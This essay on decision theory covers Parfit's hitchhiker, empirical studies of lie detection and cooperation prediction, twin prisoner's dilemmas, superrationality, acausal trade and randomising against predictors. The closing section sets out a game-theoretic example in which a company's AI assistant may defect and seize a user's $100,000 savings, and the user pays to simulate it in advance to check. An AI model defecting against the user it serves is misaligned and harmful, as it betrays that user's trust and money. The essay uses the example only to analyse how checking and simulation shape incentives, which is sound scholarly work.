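With a benefit B of $1,000,000 and a cost c of $1,000, the break-even accuracy is 50.025%. It rises to 52.6% if B is ten times c, and to 66.7% if B is twice c. If B equals c, no accuracy is enough. With the original amounts, the driver has to beat a coin toss by only about half as much as Newcomb's predictor does. This is because a one-boxer always gives up the $1,000, while a hitchhiker pays only if the driver picks her up, which happens about half the time near the break-even point.

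As in Newcomb's problem, accuracy can mislead if the driver makes one kind of error more often than the other. Let a be the chance that she believes someone who will pay, and b the chance that she believes someone who won't. Paying is better when a(B − c) > bB, which means

a − b > a × c/B.

A kind driver would rescue a dying hitchhiker whatever she promised. With such a driver, a and b are both 1, the driver's discrimination is zero, and the hitchhiker has no reason of this sort to pay. The argument for paying applies only to drivers who would leave a hitchhiker to die if they thought she was lying.

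### Detecting lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training, polygraph or other aid. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges averaged 54%. They believed 61% of true statements and rejected 47% of lies. Since they believed the other 53% of lies, their discrimination was 0.61 − 0.53, or 0.08.

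A driver this accurate would be enough to make paying worthwhile at the original stakes. Someone who will pay could expect about $609,000, and someone who won't, $530,000. Paying stops being worthwhile when B falls below about 7.6 times c. So an ordinary stranger's ability to detect lies gives a hitchhiker a reason to pay $1,000 for her life, but not for a favour worth $5,000.

These figures come from laboratory statements, many of them trivial, and a dying hitchhiker has much more at stake. Bond and DePaulo found that people who are motivated to be believed look more deceptive. They suggest that when the stakes are very high, truthful people may worry so much about being believed that they look like the stereotype of a liar. That would lower both a and b. The hitchhiker's best choice depends only on the ratio between them, so halving both would not change the stakes at which she should pay,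 though it would make her much more likely to die whichever way she chose.

Nobody in this research comes close to 99%. The best average in any sample was 73%. Some psychologists think a few people do much better than that with particular kinds of lie. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, O'Sullivan and Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists who quickly spot lies about feelings, and police officers who are good at spotting lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo dispute that people differ so much, arguing that tests with few judgments exaggerate the differences.

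*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a meta-analysis of human lie judgments, suggests that people may judge poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because there are few good ones. Of 158 cues that researchers have examined, most had no relation to lying, and the rest were generally weak. Training a driver to use better cues could therefore help only a little, at least when the driver has just met the hitchhiker and has only her behaviour to go on.

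### Predicting cooperation

A second group of experiments comes closer to the driver's task of predicting what someone will do. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan used in 1993, players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player therefore did better by defecting, whatever her partner did, but also wanted her partner to think that she would cooperate.

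Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that the game would follow. They could make promises but not enforce them. Each then predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, pooled this experiment with two replications by other researchers and three of their own, for about 700 people and 1,400 predictions. The conversations lasted between 10 and 30 minutes. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player expects cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that she expects it from someone who will defect. An odds ratio of 1 means the predictions are useless. The pooled figure was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Bond and DePaulo's averages give an odds ratio of about 1.4 for detecting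 lies.

Discrimination depends on how trusting the players are as well as on the odds ratio. If they expect cooperation from 80% of cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they expect it from 65% of defectors, and discrimination is 0.15. For any odds ratio R, discrimination can be at most (√R − 1)/(√R + 1), which is 0.19 when R is 2.19. A driver with the 80% and 65% rates would give the hitchhiker a reason to pay if B were more than about 5.2 times c.

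The individual results varied a lot. Sparks and colleagues found no sign of accurate prediction in their own first study (odds ratio 0.90). It was the only one with groups of four, so players may have had less chance to get to know each other. Of their three studies, the third had the highest odds ratio (4.0), but its players were going to learn each other's decisions, so their reputations were more clearly at stake. However, the analysis left out players who had openly promised to defect. Their partners always predicted them correctly, so including them would have raised the accuracy.

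Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, tried the experiment without announcing the game. Same-sex groups of three students chatted for ten minutes and only then learned that they would play. Each could keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive $6. The players cooperated in 66% of their decisions. They then guessed how their two partners had treated them, and how those partners had treated each other. Other students made the same guesses from videos, and some of them knew before watching what they would have to guess.

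To convert the results to discrimination, take the share of guesses that were right, subtract the share that would be right by chance, and divide by 2p(1 − p), where p is the cooperation rate:

| Who guessed | Right | Expected by chance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players, about decisions toward themselves | 109 of 206 | 108.1 | 0.01 |
| Players, about decisions between the other two | 112 of 206 | 116.5 | −0.05 |
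| Video viewers, not forewarned | 228 of 409 | 210.4 | 0.10 |
| Video viewers, forewarned | 213 of 411 | 206.6 | 0.03 |

Players would have been right more often, 66% of the time, if they had guessed "cooperate" about everybody. Only the accuracy of viewers who were not forewarned came near statistical significance, and their success came entirely from guesses about the opposite sex, a pattern that Manson and colleagues noticed only afterwards. They also tested four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to untrustworthiness: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None predicted who would defect.

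More than 90% of the players made the same decision toward both partners, so their decisions were not random and could in principle have been predicted. But 87% of the players' guesses about how a partner had treated them matched their own decision toward that partner. The players seem to have assumed that their partners would do what they themselves had done.

This habit may also explain part of the success in the announced games. Many people cooperate if they expect their partner to. If two such people talk and agree to cooperate, each can predict the other's choice from her own intentions, without reading the other's face. The announced games are still the better comparison for the hitchhiker, because she knows what the driver wants and has a strong reason to seem reliable.

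### Translucent people

Discrimination of 0.1 or 0.2 fits the philosopher David Gauthier's description of people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximizers, who break a bargain whenever it suits them, with constrained maximizers, who keep a bargain if they expect the other side to keep it. If people were transparent, constrained maximizers would do better, because nobody would make bargains with straightforward maximizers. If people were opaque, straightforward maximizers would get the same bargains and profit by breaking them. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

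Whether it pays a translucent person to be constrained depends on how well people read each other and how many others are constrained. Take the payoffs from Frank's game. Let r be the share of constrained people, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a constrained person wrongly trusts a straightforward one. In all other cases both players defect and get $1. The expected payoffs are:

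- constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)e
- straightforward: 1 + 2re

Being constrained is better when p/e > 1 + 1/r. If two thirds of people are constrained, p must be more than 2.5 times e. Players who expect cooperation from 80% of cooperators and 65% of defectors fall far short of this. Two constrained players must each recognize the other, so if their judgments are independent, p is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is slightly less than e, at 0.65.

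Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) report experimental results consistent with this in *Altruists with Green Beards*. Players predicted each other's choices better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than those who cooperated conditionally. Biologists use "green beard" to mean a visible mark that would let altruists find each other. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that the evidence does not support this account of how cooperation evolved. Frank (2005), who had proposed a related account, disputed their conclusion in the same journal issue.

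The hitchhiker's bargain is much more lopsided than these games, because she stands to gain a thousand times what she pays. People read each other well enough for honesty to benefit her, but probably not well enough when cooperating means giving up half of what a partner's cooperation is worth. Translucency is also not necessarily fixed. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race between reading others and deceiving them, in which either ability could gain the advantage.

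### How common such cases are

Soares argues that people face problems like this all the time. They form first impressions almost at once, notice expressions that others can't fully control, and want to get to know someone before hiring them or sharing a home with them. A reader of faces can be imperfect, as long as a person who was going to act differently would have given off different signs.

He gives the example of a job interview. A candidate who looks confident when she walks in will get the job, worth $100,000, however she behaves afterwards. A candidate who looks shy won't get it, and if she then acts boldly, the interviewer will laugh at her, which she counts as a loss of $10. Once the interview has begun, acting timidly can't turn out worse than acting boldly. But a candidate who knows that she will be timid looks shy, and one who knows that she will be bold looks confident. A CDT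 agent therefore decides to be timid and doesn't get the job. Boldness has the higher expected value if it makes her even a hundredth of a percentage point more likely to look confident.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) makes the broader claim that treating predictions as fixed could make CDT agents go wrong in any game where the players model each other at all.

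Both arguments assume that the signs depend on the decision. Perhaps the confident candidate doesn't mind being laughed at, and this makes her both look confident and act boldly. A shy candidate who resolved to be bold would then still look shy. Her case would resemble the smoking lesion, and the right choice for her under FDT would be to act timidly.

The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they measure only how well expectations match choices. In Manson and colleagues' experiment, for instance, players who grew up in wealthier areas cooperated more. A partner who guessed someone's background from their accent, and predicted their choice from that, would be like the predictor who checks birth certificates. The measured accuracy may therefore overstate the kind of accuracy that matters to an FDT agent.

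Soares is surely right that people constantly act on guesses about each other, but the stakes determine whether a guess should change anyone's choice. When a colleague guesses whether someone will return a borrowed book, returning it may take so little effort that even a weak guess matters. A weak guess is less likely to matter in a bargain between equals.

### Other reasons to keep a promise

Most people would probably pay the driver, but few would give FDT's reason. One alternative explanation is reputation. The driver might tell others, or the two might deal with each other again, and a CDT agent would pay if she expected to lose more than $1,000 by not paying. Experimenters try to rule this out with anonymous games played only once, but Sparks and colleagues doubt that players fully believe in the anonymity. Even pictures of eyes can make people more cooperative, and students at the same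 university who have just talked face to face may well expect to meet again.

People may also keep promises because they think it right or would feel guilty otherwise. A CDT agent pays if breaking her word would feel worse than losing $1,000, because she cares about more than the money. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

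Frank's account combines moral motives with prediction. He argues that emotions such as sympathy make people generous and also produce expressions that are hard to fake, so others can recognize generous people as good partners. The honest hitchhiker pays because of what she feels, though she also benefits from being readable. Frank holds that economists may attribute such motives to people only if they can plausibly show that having them doesn't make people poorer in competition with others.

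An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If reputation is the reason, people should break more promises when nobody can ever find out. To test whether prediction matters, the experimenter could tell some players, after they had promised, that a coin toss had decided whether they would get help, so their promise had made no difference. An FDT agent who cared only about money would pay if she thought the driver might have been reading her, but not if she knew a coin toss had decided. Someone who felt bound by her word would pay even after a coin toss.

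The size of the benefit also matters. If the driver can tell lies from truths as well as Bond and DePaulo's average judge, an FDT agent who cares only about money should not pay if the benefit is less than about 7.6 times the cost. Guilt about breaking a promise need not change at that threshold, but gratitude might, since people may feel they owe more to someone who has done more for them.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how people reason, because a hitchhiker who pays out of habit gets the same ride as one who has worked through FDT. Soares himself notes that people may have acquired their sense of honour and concern for reputation from repeated dealings in small groups, and that these can still serve them well with a stranger they meet only once.

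## The twin prisoner's dilemma when the twins are not exact copies

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player works out what she herself will do and infers that the other will do the same, because the other thinks as she does. She does this without studying the other player, whereas a driver deciding whether to trust a hitchhiker has to study the hitchhiker.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They can't communicate, but both know they reason the same way.

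A CDT agent defects for the same dominance reason that she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her twin also defects, so each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would be good news. An FDT agent also cooperates, because she sees herself as choosing the conclusion of a line of reasoning, and her twin is going through the same reasoning.

### Another person as a rough copy

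Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take a transparent box with $1,000 in it or leave it, and if she leaves it, her partner receives $1,000,000. She may also get a million herself, but nothing she does now will affect whether she gets it. Newcomb's agent is in the same position, except that the agent's million depends on a prediction about the agent, while the prisoner's million depends on what her partner does.

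Lewis argues that a prisoner's partner can play the role of Newcomb's predictor without thinking about the prisoner at all. A prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make one, since a machine could fill the box whenever some process had an outcome that would justify predicting one-boxing. An especially good process would be to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it did. Crude replicas have some predictive power too, and the easiest one to find is another person facing the same choice, as the prisoner's partner does.

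The partner doesn't have to be a good replica. Lewis averages the probability that the partner will match the agent if she takes the thousand and the probability that he will match her if she leaves it. This average must exceed 50.05%, the break-even point for Newcomb's problem with the standard prizes. A partner who would cooperate whatever the agent did averages only 50%. Lewis's condition is equivalent to a discrimination of more than 0.001.

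Lewis thought that an ordinary fellow prisoner might well meet this standard. Defecting is the right choice under every theory if the fellow prisoner doesn't meet it, whether because the two aren't alike enough, because both tend to choose at random, or because the thousand is worth too much compared with the million. *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (Woodward 2006) rejects the equivalence altogether. But whether or not the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, a prisoner's reason to cooperate depends on whether her partner is enough like her.

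Lewis would take both boxes, and he would defect no matter how alike the partners were or how sure they were of deciding alike. Leslie (1991) thinks that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines having an exact double in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as causing for ensuring that something gets done.

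### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each to make a single choice that would count against all nineteen others in a prisoner's dilemma. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

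Hofstadter hoped that all the players would cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone can settle the question, it must settle it the same way for everybody, just as two schoolchildren who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player gets more if everyone cooperates. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on this, and so on.

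None of this requires one player's choice to influence another's. Suppose a child writes 49, checks her work and changes it to 39. The answers in the other children's envelopes stay the same, but she changes her belief about what they are. Hofstadter thinks a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise her beliefs about the other players in the same way.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter complained that some of the cooperators had chosen to cooperate for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Another friend didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

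The result is awkward for superrationality, but it doesn't show that the friends reasoned in unrelated ways. Several defectors gave the same argument, that defecting pays more whatever the others do. They may have reasoned quite similarly and reached the answer Hofstadter didn't want.

One of them, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and correctly estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had treated his own decision as independent of the others', even though he had just used himself as a model of them.

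### Slips and differences in reasoning

Twins who are not exact copies can differ in at least two ways. They may reason alike but sometimes fail to do what they decided, or they may reason differently. Under Hofstadter's payoffs, these two differences have very different effects on the case for cooperating.

Take two players who share their reasoning completely. Each means to do what it recommends, but with probability e she slips and does the opposite, independently of the other. To find out what the shared reasoning should recommend, compare each player's payoff under the two recommendations:

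- If neither slips, a recommendation to cooperate gets her $3 instead of $1, so she gains $2. This has probability (1 − e)².
- If both slip, she gets $1 instead of $3, so she loses $2. This has probability e².
- If exactly one slips, one player gets $5 and the other gets nothing, whichever act the reasoning recommended. Each is equally likely to be the lucky one, so the recommendation makes no difference on average.

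The advantage of cooperating is therefore 2(1 − e)² − 2e², which simplifies to

(3 − 1)(1 − 2e).

This is positive for every e below one half. Cooperating is worth $1.60 more than defecting if each player slips 10% of the time, and $0.40 more if each slips 40% of the time.

Now suppose that nobody slips, but the other player shares the agent's reasoning only with probability r. Otherwise he reasons in some unrelated way and cooperates half the time. If he shares her reasoning, she gains $2 by cooperating, as before. If he doesn't, cooperating gets her $1.50 on average and defecting gets her $3, so she loses $1.50 by cooperating. Cooperating pays only if

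2r > 1.5(1 − r), or r > 3/7,

which is about 43%. The threshold doesn't depend much on how often an unrelated player cooperates. It is one third if he never does and one half if he always does.

Random slips therefore weaken the case for cooperating much less than differences in reasoning do. Slips make it less certain that the players will get what they intended, but a recommendation to defect would suffer from them just as much. A player with unrelated reasoning gives the agent a positive reason to defect, because her decision is no guide to his. The two kinds of difference can lead to opposite advice even when the players act alike equally often:

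| How often the players act alike | Advantage of cooperating if they differ only by slips | Advantage of cooperating if they differ only in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 82% | $1.60 | $0.74 |
| 68% | $1.20 | −$0.24 |
| 52% | $0.40 | −$1.36 |

So an agent who knows that two people have made the same choice 68% of the time also needs to know why they differed the rest of the time.

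The tolerance for slips depends on the agent being as likely to slip as her twin. If she is sure that she will carry out her own decision, and only her twin slips, cooperating is better only if e is less than 2/7, or about 29%. Her decision is then exactly as strong evidence about what her twin will do as it would be about someone who shares her reasoning with probability 1 − 2e. But if she avoids slips by being careful, a twin who reasons as she does is probably being careful too.

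Slips can also do more damage in a larger group. In a game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Once each of the other nineteen has more than about an 11% chance of pressing, refraining pays less on average than the sure $100. A player who thinks someone might waver therefore has a reason to press, and she can expect the others to see it too. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". Such doubt can't start in the two-player dilemma if both players slip equally often, because cooperating remains the better recommendation at every slip rate below one half.

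The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. When the payoffs are the million and the thousand, an agent should cooperate if the chance that her partner shares her reasoning is more than one in a thousand. With Hofstadter's payoffs, that chance must be more than three in seven, so how alike people are matters much more.

### How far people share a decision procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts with twins that are two copies of a deterministic program with identical inputs, so whatever one writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's, light-years away. He then introduces small differences, such as copying errors, hats of different colors, or some randomness in their surroundings. The twins may no longer write the same words, but he thinks it very plausible that their choices to cooperate or defect would remain strongly correlated, and that they should take this into account.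 He would even cooperate with a copy whose goals someone had changed, if their choices were correlated enough and both stood to gain enough.

Some small differences matter more than hats do because they can make the twins reason differently. Suppose one twin sees a light that means the other has already chosen. She may conclude that she can no longer make any difference and defect, while her twin, who saw no light and so didn't have that argument, cooperates. Carlsmith also grants that cooperating seems most compelling when the twins' choices would match whatever they did. If they were playing for toy money and choosing on a whim, fairly minor psychological differences might soon lead them to choose differently. They might still make the same choice once real money was at stake.

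Soares thinks much less has to match. In *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, addressed to Carlsmith, he argues that two people need to share only a decision algorithm to cooperate, not a whole mind. His example is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after the stag. A hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing and would have done better to catch a hare. If Soares and Carlsmith both recognized that they were in a stag hunt, they would do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. If they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, they would probably fail, because too much of each man's personality would go into the drawing.

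On this view, people can make themselves more alike by reducing a problem to its simplest form. But Soares adds that when someone is still wavering between decision theories, much more of her individual makeup affects her choice. Her answer may depend on her temperament and on which argument she heard last. This suggests that r is lowest among undecided people, for whom Yudkowsky's argument from strong opinions also fails.

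Soares answers the objection that real predictors are never perfect by splitting the problem into the case where the prediction is accurate and the case where it isn't. He claims that CDT, EDT and FDT all combine such cases in the same way, so they must disagree about at least one of them, and he thinks it is the accurate one. The calculation with r splits the problem this way, and it shows that the right choice may depend on the inaccurate case too. At r = 0.4, an agent who would cooperate with a perfect twin should defect. A CDT agent might also refuse to split the problem by accuracy, because her choice causally affects whether the prediction is accurate.

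Carlsmith describes another difficulty, raised by Abram Demski. The more someone's choice depends on an unusual decision theory, the fewer people's choices it is correlated with. For example, a voter on a remote island might vote because she takes her own choice as evidence about how many other people vote, but her choice may be evidence mainly about other decision theorists. Carlsmith replies that many people may follow a rough version of the same reasoning without being able to state it, and that the size of the correlation is an empirical question.

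The limited evidence suggests that r is low between strangers. In Manson and colleagues' experiment, one player's choice barely predicted her partner's, although most players treated it as a guide. Cooperating cost a player half of what it gave her partner, so it would have been worthwhile only if discrimination exceeded 0.5. Philosophers who have studied Newcomb's problem aren't much more alike in their choices. In the 2020 survey, two philosophers picked at random from those who chose one box or two would agree only about 51% of the time.

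Hofstadter might reply that a typical person's own choice is a sample of what people do, but it is a sample of only one. Suppose a player considers every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she finds herself cooperating, she should give another player a two-thirds chance of cooperating, and if she finds herself defecting, a one-third chance. This is a discrimination of 1/3. With Hofstadter's payoffs, she can expect $2 from cooperating and $2.33 from defecting, so she should defect. If she has already seen seven other people choose, her own choice adds less evidence, and discrimination falls to 1/10. An FDT agent might give her own choice even less weight, because some of what people have in common has nothing to do with how they reason.

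### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who can't communicate with or affect each other. Each does something that the other wants because she predicts that the other will do the same for her. They may have quite different goals, and each may be unsure whether the other exists.

The distinction between slips and differences in reasoning applies here too. Suppose each party can help the other, giving up c so that the other gains B. If they share their reasoning but each slips with probability e, a decision to help is worth (B − c)(1 − 2e) more to each of them than a decision not to. This is positive whenever B is greater than c and e is below one half. If the other party shares the agent's reasoning only with probability r, helping is worthwhile only if rB is greater than c. If the other party might not exist, r must be higher. For example, if there is a 50%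 chance that he exists and B is ten times c, r must be more than 20%.

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that chaos limits such trade, because a trader has to predict the other party well enough to know that he will keep his side of the bargain. This rules out trades in behaviour that chaos determines. They allow that people could still pursue trades or follow norms that don't require a detailed model of anyone else.

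They are right about choices that chaos determines completely. If a decision is equally likely to come out either way whatever the reasoning behind it, e is one half and there is nothing to gain from trading. But a trader only needs good enough odds that the other party will keep his side, not certainty, so chaos that occasionally changes a decision would leave most of the trade's value intact.

It also matters how chaos affects the decision. Two copies of a brain might diverge within seconds and still reach the same conclusion. Chaos works like a slip if it occasionally makes someone act against a conclusion that both parties have reached. But it could also lead them to notice different considerations and so reach different conclusions, in which case it works like a difference in reasoning and could easily push r below the threshold. Heninger and Johnson allow for both possibilities, saying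 that chaotic behaviour may have stable statistics but that the statistics themselves might also change chaotically.

They also give a reason to think that the twins' way of predicting each other works well. A person who imagines herself in someone else's position is using a brain with much the same structure as the one she wants to predict, so her guess may be more accurate than a very detailed simulation, which chaos would soon make inaccurate. They compare this to weather forecasting, where historical averages are more accurate than detailed models for dates far enough ahead. Buresh's forecast of six or seven cooperators is a small success for the method, but it was about a group, and Manson and colleagues' players did badly at predicting individual partners.

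This may be why norms can survive where individual trades can't. One of Hofstadter's examples is a gas shortage in a very cold winter, when the authorities ask every household to turn its thermostat down to 60 degrees and nobody can check who has complied. A householder doesn't need a model of any particular neighbour. Suppose she values the comfort she would give up at $10 and each other household's compliance at one cent. In a city of 100,000 households, she does better by complying if slightly more than 1% of them share her reasoning and will act on whatever conclusion it leads to. That is far below 3/7, though nobody has measured whether the true share is 1% or practically zero. If Demski is right, the share will be smaller for a householder who complies because of decision theory than for one who complies because it seems fair.

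## An agent who tries to be unpredictable

Slips and bad guesses make people unintentionally hard to predict, but an agent can also try to defeat a predictor on purpose. She can flip a coin to decide, or find out what the predictor expects and do the opposite. Flipping a coin helps her in some cases and costs her a lot of money in others, and doing the opposite works only if the predictor reveals the forecast.

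### Tossing a coin in Newcomb's problem

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability h. She takes one box on heads and both on tails. The predictor knows h but can't foresee the toss. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't cover such an agent, so we have to add a rule for what the predictor does.

Perhaps she fills the box with probability h, as Hoang's predictor does. The agent then has a chance h of finding the million, however her coin lands, and she also gets the small prize k on tails. She can expect

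hM + (1 − h)k.

With the standard prizes, each percentage point she adds to her chance of two-boxing gains her $10 on average and costs her $10,000. She therefore does best by always one-boxing, and has no reason to toss a coin.

A predictor who wanted to be right as often as possible would instead guess whichever act was more likely, and so fill the box only if h was more than one half. The agent should then use a coin that only just favours heads. If h is 51%, the agent is sure of the million and can expect another $490. As h falls towards one half, the agent's expected total rises towards $1,000,500.

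Nozick chose a third rule, under which the predictor leaves the box empty if she expects the agent to randomise consciously, whether by tossing a coin or by going by the colour of the next object the agent sees. An agent who randomises then gets only the small prize, and only if the coin or colour selects both boxes.

| Chance of one-boxing | Box filled with that chance | Box filled if the chance is above 50% | Box empty for anyone who randomises |
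|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | $990,010 | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| 75% | $750,250 | $1,000,250 | $250 |
| 51% | $510,490 | $1,000,490 | $490 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

So a coin beats plain one-boxing only against the predictor with a cutoff, and even then it is a bad bet unless that predictor measures h very precisely. If the predictor mistook a 51% coin for one below 50% once in 2,000 games, the agent would lose about $500 per game on average, which is more than the agent gains by using the coin.

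Tossing a coin keeps the predictor from knowing how the agent will act, but not from knowing that she has decided to toss it. Once it has landed heads, she could make another $1,000 by ignoring it and taking both boxes, because the predictor did not know how it would land. But if she is someone who would do that, her chance of one-boxing was already zero before the toss, and a predictor who knows her well will have left the box empty.

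### Noise that nobody chose

The same three rules show what happens to an agent who doesn't want to be random but is. Suppose she decides firmly, and then some disturbance makes her do the opposite with probability e. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to the agent's true chance of one-boxing, deciding to one-box is worth

(1 − 2e)(M − k)

more than deciding to two-box. At a slip rate of 10% that is $799,200, and it stays positive until e reaches one half. This is the result for twins who slip equally often, with different prizes.

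If the predictor uses a cutoff, a one-boxer whose choices are slightly noisy does a little better than a perfectly steady one, because she sometimes takes the extra $1,000 by mistake. But if the predictor left the box empty for everyone who was at all random, intentionally or not, she should decide to two-box. If she slipped 10% of the time, she could expect $900 from deciding to two-box and $100 from deciding to one-box. Nozick's stipulation doesn't go this far, since it covers only people who randomise consciously.

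Lenders respond to risk in similar ways. One may charge more interest the less likely a borrower is to repay, and another may lend to anyone above a certain credit score. A lender who refused everyone who might not repay would have no customers. Likewise, even if the brain turned out to be noisy, whether to one-box would still depend on how noisy it is and how the predictor responds to the noise.

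### Death in Damascus

Tossing a coin is much more useful when the predictor wants to catch the agent. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper devised the standard case, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds dollar values to it. Death visits an agent in Damascus and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday, Death predicted which city she would choose and decided to go there, and his predictions are never wrong. If they are in different cities tomorrow, she lives, which she values at $1,000.

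CDT's advice to her changes with how sure she is that she will stay. If she is 90% sure, then Death is probably in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 to her and fleeing is worth $899. That makes her more likely to flee. But as she becomes more likely to flee, Death becomes more likely to be in Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. On the account of CDT that the philosopher James Joyce defends, she keeps adjusting until she is 50.05% sure of staying. The two cities are then equally attractive, and she may choose either.

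Tossing a coin in her head doesn't help, because Death can foresee the result of that too. She dies wherever she goes, and about half the time she has also paid a dollar for the journey. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever her procedure sends her, so she stays in Damascus and saves the dollar.

In the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of the problem, a seller offers a better coin for $1. This coin is truly indeterministic, so even Death can only guess how it will land. The journey to Aleppo is now free. An agent who buys the coin has a 50% chance of living, which is worth $499 to her after subtracting the coin's price, while one who doesn't buy it is certain to die. She should buy it according to EDT and FDT, but not according to CDT. Whatever a CDT agent believes about where Death has gone, at least one of the two cities looks worth $500 or more to her, which is better than $499.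 She compares the coin with a trip to the safer city as if she could decide on that trip without Death having foreseen it.

Death doesn't have to be infallible for the coin to be worth buying. If he foresees her deliberate choices with accuracy q, the coin raises her chance of living from 1 − q to one half, so she should pay up to

(q − 1/2) × $1,000.

Bond and DePaulo's judges were right about lies 54% of the time. At that accuracy, the coin is worth $40. An agent hiding from an ordinary person gains rather little by randomising, because that person wasn't likely to find her anyway.

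People who try to randomise without a device are bad at it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson describes a program he once wrote to predict whether a person would press the G or H key next, when they could press the two in any order they liked. It guessed whichever key had more often followed the last few presses. This crude method was right about 70% of the time. If Death could predict that well, an agent who relied on her own sense of randomness would live 30% of the time, and a real coin would be worth $200 to her.

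In Damascus the agent wants the predictor to be wrong whichever city she picks, but in Newcomb's problem she wants the predictor to expect one particular act, so being unpredictable works against her. An agent who can't be unpredictable may still have an option that is good even when Death foresees it. In another variant, she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there she gets to speak with the gods, which she values at $1,501, so she comes out $500 ahead. If Death has gone elsewhere, she survives but ends up $1 worse off. CDT rejects the climb because, wherever Death is, she would do better in either city. An FDT agent climbs, meets Death at the top, and does a dollar better than she would with the seller's coin.

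### When the predictor has something to lose

Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how much money it gives away. Most people who try to predict others are risking their own money, and they may also have to pay for information. Game theorists have worked out what both sides should do in that case. They mostly have AI agents in mind, but their results also apply to other kinds of prediction.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) starts with a simulator who learns exactly what the other player will do. In its example, Alice can hand her savings of $100,000 to a company's AI assistant. If the assistant cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. If Alice can't check what the assistant will do, she should expect it to defect, so she should keep her money in the bank. Now suppose she can pay $7,000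 to have a programmer run the assistant beforehand and see what it does.

Alice can't check every time, because the company would then always cooperate and checking would waste $7,000. If she stopped checking, the company would defect. In the equilibrium that involves checking, Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts the company without checking, while the company defects 7% of the time. On average she makes $16,250 and the company makes $25,000, so both do better than if nobody could be simulated.

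If the check becomes cheaper, Alice still checks five times in six, because that rate stops the company from preferring to defect, but the company defects less often. Simulation doesn't always help both sides. It benefits only the simulator in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, and it can make everyone worse off when people will cooperate only if they can keep something private.

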